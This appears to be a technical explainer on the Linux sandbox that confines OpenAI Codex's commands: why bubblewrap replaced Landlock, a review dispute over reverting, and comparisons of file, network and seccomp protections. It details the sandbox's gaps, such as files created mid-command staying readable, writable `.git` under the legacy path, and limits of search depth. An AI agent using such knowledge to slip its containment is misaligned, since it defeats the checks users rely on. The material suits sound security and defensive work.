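| `LandlockRestrict` error on the legacy path | Landlock is missing, inactive or blocked by the container. | Run the Python test where Codex runs. Enable Landlock at boot, update the container software or go back to bubblewrap. |
| Commands run on the legacy path but can empty files outside the workspace | The kernel is older than 6.2 and enforces only part of the ruleset. | Use bubblewrap or a newer kernel. |
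| Commands can change `.git` | Codex is using Landlock without the read-only mounts. | Use bubblewrap. |
| Startup warning that `bwrap` is missing | Codex has fallen back on its bundled copy. | Install the distribution's `bubblewrap` package. |
| "setting up uid map" or "Failed RTM_NEWADDR" on Ubuntu | AppArmor's exception does not cover this copy of `bwrap`. | Update Codex and use `/usr/bin/bwrap`. On Ubuntu 24.04, load the extra profile. |
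| "Creating new namespace failed" in a container | The container refuses namespaces, or an old Codex is running as root. | Update Codex, then change the container's profile, try the legacy path or rely on the container as the boundary. |
| Codex rejects commands on WSL1 | WSL1 has no user namespaces. | Move to WSL2 or use Codex on Windows directly. |
| Every command fails after a change to the writable roots | One of the directories does not exist. | Create the directory or remove it from the list. |
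| Codex stops at launch and names `untrusted` | Version 0.149.0 removed this approval policy. | Change the setting to `on-request`. |

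## Why did bubblewrap replace Landlock as the default?

OpenAI switched mainly because Landlock could not keep `.git` read-only inside a writable project, so a command could plant a Git hook there. OpenAI first tried to add this protection to the Landlock sandbox but gave up after a day. Bubblewrap can protect `.git`, limit reads and provide a controlled route to the network, but it needs user namespaces, which some hosts forbid.

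### From extra mounts to a new default

OpenAI's *Commit graph* (2026), a list of changes to the sandbox code, gives the sequence:

| Date in 2026 | Pull request | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 14 January | 9112 | The helper mounts `.git` and similar paths read-only before it applies Landlock. |
| 14 January | 9250 | The helper skips these mounts if the system refuses a user namespace. |
| 15 January | 9300 | OpenAI removes the mounts. |
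| 2 February | 10413 | OpenAI adds bubblewrap's source code to the Codex repository. |
| 4 February | 9938 | Users can try bubblewrap through an experimental setting. |
| 10 February | 11113 | Bubblewrap gains a separate network namespace for commands without network access. |
| 21 February | 11293 | Commands under bubblewrap can reach the network through Codex's proxy. |
| 27 February | 12369 | Bubblewrap can limit reading to chosen directories. |
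| 11 March | 13996 | Bubblewrap becomes the default. |
| 23 March | 15338 | OpenAI fixes a failure on older distributions and keeps bubblewrap as the default. |

The January mounts stayed in the main branch for about 25 hours, and OpenAI had to repair them twice in that time. The first repair made the helper look up the user's ID numbers before creating the user namespace, because a process sees different numbers afterwards. The second, pull request 9250, left `.git` writable on some systems. The removal message doesn't give a reason, but two faults in one day suggest that the mounting code was not ready.

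In pull request 9938, OpenAI gave three reasons for the switch: a more uniform way to isolate files, the option of read-only directories among the writable ones, and finer network controls. The switch also let OpenAI use an established tool, on which the Linux app system Flatpak relies, instead of its own mounting code. Bubblewrap still needs a user namespace, so the switch did not remove that requirement.

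The trial lasted five weeks and exposed some faults. At first, commands run under bubblewrap could access only `/dev/null` in `/dev`. Git and cryptographic libraries read random numbers from `/dev/urandom` and could fail without it, so on 18 February OpenAI gave commands a small set of standard devices.

Pull request 13996, *refactor: make bubblewrap the default Linux sandbox*, removed the experimental setting and added `use_legacy_landlock`, which is off by default. It also deleted the menu text that encouraged users to try bubblewrap for stronger file and network controls "than Landlock alone", such as read-only `.git` and `.codex` directories. The change reached users in version 0.115.0 within six days.

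### Pull request 15338: the proposal to go back

On 20 March, Bolin opened pull request 15338 to make Landlock the default again. Sandboxed commands were failing on distributions with an old bubblewrap because Codex used the `--argv0` option, which bubblewrap added in version 0.9.0. The pull request originally changed a single word, which turned `use_legacy_landlock` on for everyone.

OpenAI's automated reviewer, itself a Codex agent, raised three objections:

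- **Protected paths would become writable.** The sandbox policy attaches read-only exceptions for `.git`, `.git/hooks` and `.codex` to each writable root, but the Landlock code uses only the root. The reviewer called this "a real regression in the default Linux sandbox".
- **Proxied networking would stop.** Only the bubblewrap path sets up the route to the proxy. On the Landlock path, the helper would install the standard seccomp filter, and sessions that depend on the proxy would have no network access at all.
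- **Codex would reject finer file policies.** A profile that hides a directory, for example, works with bubblewrap, but the helper stops with an error if it has to enforce the same profile with Landlock.

The reviewer gave the first two objections higher priority than the third. Bolin then renamed the pull request and rewrote the change. In his final description, he accepted all three points, saying that the switch would have avoided the failure but weakened the default sandbox.

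Going back to Landlock would also have been a poor fit for the affected machines. Ubuntu 22.04 and Debian 12 both came with a bubblewrap older than 0.9.0, and their original kernels support only Landlock version 1 or 2, neither of which can stop a command from emptying the user's files.

The merged version leaves `use_legacy_landlock` off. The helper checks the system bubblewrap's help text for `--argv0` and runs the copy bundled with Codex if the option is missing. Codex also shows a warning at startup. One human reviewer asked why Codex didn't always use the bundled copy, and Bolin pointed to the AppArmor failures on Ubuntu, which affected that copy.

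Another reviewer, evawong-oai, asked about the same failures and whether anybody had tried the fix on one of the older distributions. The discussion contains no answer. The tests listed in the pull request check which copy the helper chooses and when the warning appears, so they wouldn't have found a bundled copy that AppArmor blocks. Bolin merged the change on 23 March. By 28 April, OpenAI had replaced this part of the change so that the helper kept using an old system copy but started its second round without `--argv0`.

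### Does the legacy path protect `.git`?

OpenAI's documents are inconsistent about whether `.git` stays read-only under the legacy option. The README of 28 April describes this option as "Legacy Landlock + mount protections", which implies that `.git` stays read-only. According to the automated review of 20 March, it becomes writable.

The code supports the review. Pull request 9300 removed the mounting step on 15 January and left its source file in place but unused. None of the changes listed up to 20 March restores the step, and *zerobox-linux-sandbox*, the copy of the helper's code from about May, still ignores the read-only exceptions. The README's phrase already appears in the version of 4 February, almost three weeks after the mounting step was removed, and was probably left over from the January design. A user who selects the legacy path because of that phrase gets less protection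 than the README describes.

### How the two paths compare

This table describes the Codex code of spring 2026. Landlock itself can do more than Codex asks of it.

| | Legacy Landlock path | Bubblewrap |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only path inside a writable root | Stays writable | Read-only |
| Hidden path inside a readable directory | Not available | Codex covers it with an empty directory or a substitute file |
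| Reading limited to chosen directories | Not available | Commands see only those directories |
| Network off | Seccomp filter | Seccomp filter and separate network namespace |
| Network only through the proxy | Not available | Available |
| User namespaces | Not needed | Needed |
| Kernel | Linux 5.13 or later, with the full ruleset from 6.10 | Does not depend on Landlock |

Bubblewrap can protect a path that does not exist yet. If a project has no `.codex` directory, a command could create one and fill it with settings for the next session. The sandbox helper prevents this by mounting `/dev/null` at that name. It does the same when a protected path contains a symbolic link, because a command could otherwise redirect the link.

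Codex can also hide files by name pattern, such as `.env` files, which often hold passwords. With the setting `"**/*.env" = "none"`, it finds and hides matching files before running each command. It searches with ripgrep, or with its own code if ripgrep is not installed. If ripgrep is installed but fails, Codex does not run the command. Codex does not update the list of hidden files once the command starts, so a matching file that another program creates while the command is running remains readable. Users can limit the search depth to save time in large projects, but matching files below that depth remain readable.

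All this depends on Codex making the mounts in the right order. If Codex covers a directory inside a project to hide it and then makes the project writable, the directory reappears. OpenAI fixed such errors on 7 March, four days before the default changed, and twice more on 12 March. Landlock doesn't have this problem because its rules work in any order.

A Landlock ruleset could limit a command's reading to a list of directories, so OpenAI could have restricted reading without bubblewrap. But bubblewrap also hides directories outside the list, so the command can't test whether a particular file exists there.

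OpenAI also supplies a standard list of system directories, including `/usr`, `/etc` and the Nix package manager's directories, so a user who wants to restrict reading doesn't have to find every shared library. The list would be just as useful with Landlock.

The main difference in daily use is the network proxy, which lets Codex ask the user about each destination (host, protocol and port) separately. If three commands try to reach two websites, the user sees two questions. On the legacy path, the user can only turn the network off or open it completely.

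### User namespaces and the kernel code they expose

Salaün, Landlock's main developer, argues in the kernel documentation that namespaces can help build sandboxes but "are not designed for access-control". He says they lack fine-grained restrictions and that their complexity can cause security problems, especially when untrusted programs can manipulate them.

His first point applies only partly to Codex. Landlock distinguishes more kinds of action than bubblewrap does. It could let a command change existing files but not delete them, whereas a mount is either writable or read-only. Codex does not use these distinctions, since it allows every action beneath a writable root. It does need exceptions for particular paths, and bubblewrap gives finer control over those.

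The point about complexity is stronger, because a process inside a user namespace can reach the kernel code for mounting filesystems and configuring networks, and a bug in that code may let the process take over the machine.

But choosing the legacy path on a host that permits user namespaces removes only part of this risk. Commands can still create these namespaces themselves, although Landlock's ban on mounting keeps them from reaching some of the code.

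The legacy path has a clearer advantage where an administrator has banned user namespaces, because it works under the ban without the exception that bubblewrap needs. Exempting only bubblewrap, as Ubuntu does, is much safer than lifting the ban for every program.

### The case for Landlock

On a server or in a container that forbids user namespaces, the legacy path may be the only sandbox available. It still prevents much of the damage a bad command could do, even though it leaves `.git` exposed.

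Landlock also has fewer ways to fail at startup. The helper makes a few system calls and does not need to find a second program, check its version or rebuild the filesystem. Besides the AppArmor and `--argv0` failures, bubblewrap had a problem with symbolic links in its first week as the default. If Ana opened her project through a link, bubblewrap could try to start the command in a directory that did not exist in the rebuilt filesystem. OpenAI fixed this on 16 March. The command would have started normally with Landlock, which does not change the filesystem layout.

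These are good reasons to keep Landlock as an option but weaker reasons to make it the default, because startup failures are visible and OpenAI fixed them within days. A writable `.git`, by contrast, produces no error, and the user may not notice a planted hook before it runs.

OpenAI could also have combined mounts with Landlock, as it did in January. According to the April README, the inner helper adds only `no_new_privs` and the seccomp filter when bubblewrap is active. Adding Landlock would protect the user's files if Codex made a mount writable by mistake, unless the mistake was in the list of writable roots that the mounts and Landlock both use.

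### Do Landlock versions 9 to 12 change the comparison?

None of them lets a rule withdraw a permission that a parent directory has granted, so `.git` would stay writable with a ruleset like Codex's. On other points, the newer versions would help:

| Version | Possible use in Codex | Effect on the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Refuse connections to local services such as Docker's while the network is on | Closes a gap on both paths |
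| 10 | Allow TCP connections only to the proxy's port, and no UDP | Gives the legacy path a rough substitute for the proxy route |
| 11 | Set `no_new_privs` while enforcing the ruleset | None |
| 12 | Forbid new namespaces and the use of privileges inside them | Exposes less kernel code on both paths |

A port rule would not fully replace the proxy route, because it would also let a command connect to an outside server on the same port number as the proxy.

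Landlock version 12 would strengthen the argument about kernel code. On the legacy Landlock path, Codex could forbid the creation of new namespaces from the start, and the kernel would also deny namespace types added in later releases unless a rule allowed them. On the bubblewrap path, the host would still have to permit user namespaces so that bubblewrap could run.

Codex uses none of these features, and few users could benefit yet, since even Ubuntu 26.04 came with a kernel too old for version 9. Over time, the newer versions make Landlock more useful as an addition to bubblewrap, but they don't remove the main reason for the switch.

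### What seccomp adds when bubblewrap removes the network

A network namespace with no route to the outside already stops web requests and name lookups. The seccomp filter still covers several things that the namespace does not:

- **Local services.** A Unix socket with a path belongs to the filesystem, so a command in a separate network namespace can still find Docker's socket. The filter refuses `connect`.
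- **Other processes' memory.** The separate process namespace hides most possible targets, and the filter also covers the other programs that the same command starts.
- **Kernel code.** A command that created its own user namespace could try to configure a firewall there, which would give it access to a large and complicated part of the kernel. It would need a netlink socket for this, and the filter allows only Unix sockets. Blocking io_uring closes off another part.

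When Codex first used bubblewrap, the seccomp filter was also the only thing that blocked network access. The experimental version of 4 February isolated processes but not the network, and OpenAI added the network namespace six days later.

The filter, which is the second barrier, also blocks local test servers, even though they would be safe inside their own network namespace. OpenAI could allow internet sockets whenever the namespace is in place, as it already does for proxied traffic, but then only the namespace would keep those sockets off the internet. That seems a reasonable tradeoff for web developers, but less so for people who run unfamiliar code.

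### What remains of Landlock in Codex

The newest code that shows the option, from spring 2026, lets a user select Landlock with `features.use_legacy_landlock = true` in the configuration file or `-c use_legacy_landlock=true` on the command line. According to the April README, finer-grained file policies still use bubblewrap with this option set, so they fail on a host without user namespaces.

OpenAI labelled the Landlock setting "stable" when it introduced it but put "legacy" in its name. Its documentation tells users on Linux and WSL2 to install bubblewrap first, and OpenAI added new features such as proxy routing and hidden files only to the bubblewrap sandbox. A release later in 2026 may well have dropped the Landlock option.

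A user can check which sandbox Codex is using by turning the setting on and running `codex sandbox` with an ordinary `workspace-write` policy to create a new file under `.git` in a throwaway project. Codex is using Landlock if the file appears, and is still using bubblewrap if the command fails with the error "Read-only file system".

The name Landlock in the code does not reliably show that Landlock is running. After pull request 13996, the code still called the whole Linux sandbox `SandboxType::Landlock`, even when it used bubblewrap. The file `landlock.rs` also contains the seccomp filter, which both the bubblewrap and Landlock paths use, so for an ordinary user since March 2026, the code in that file mostly blocks network access.
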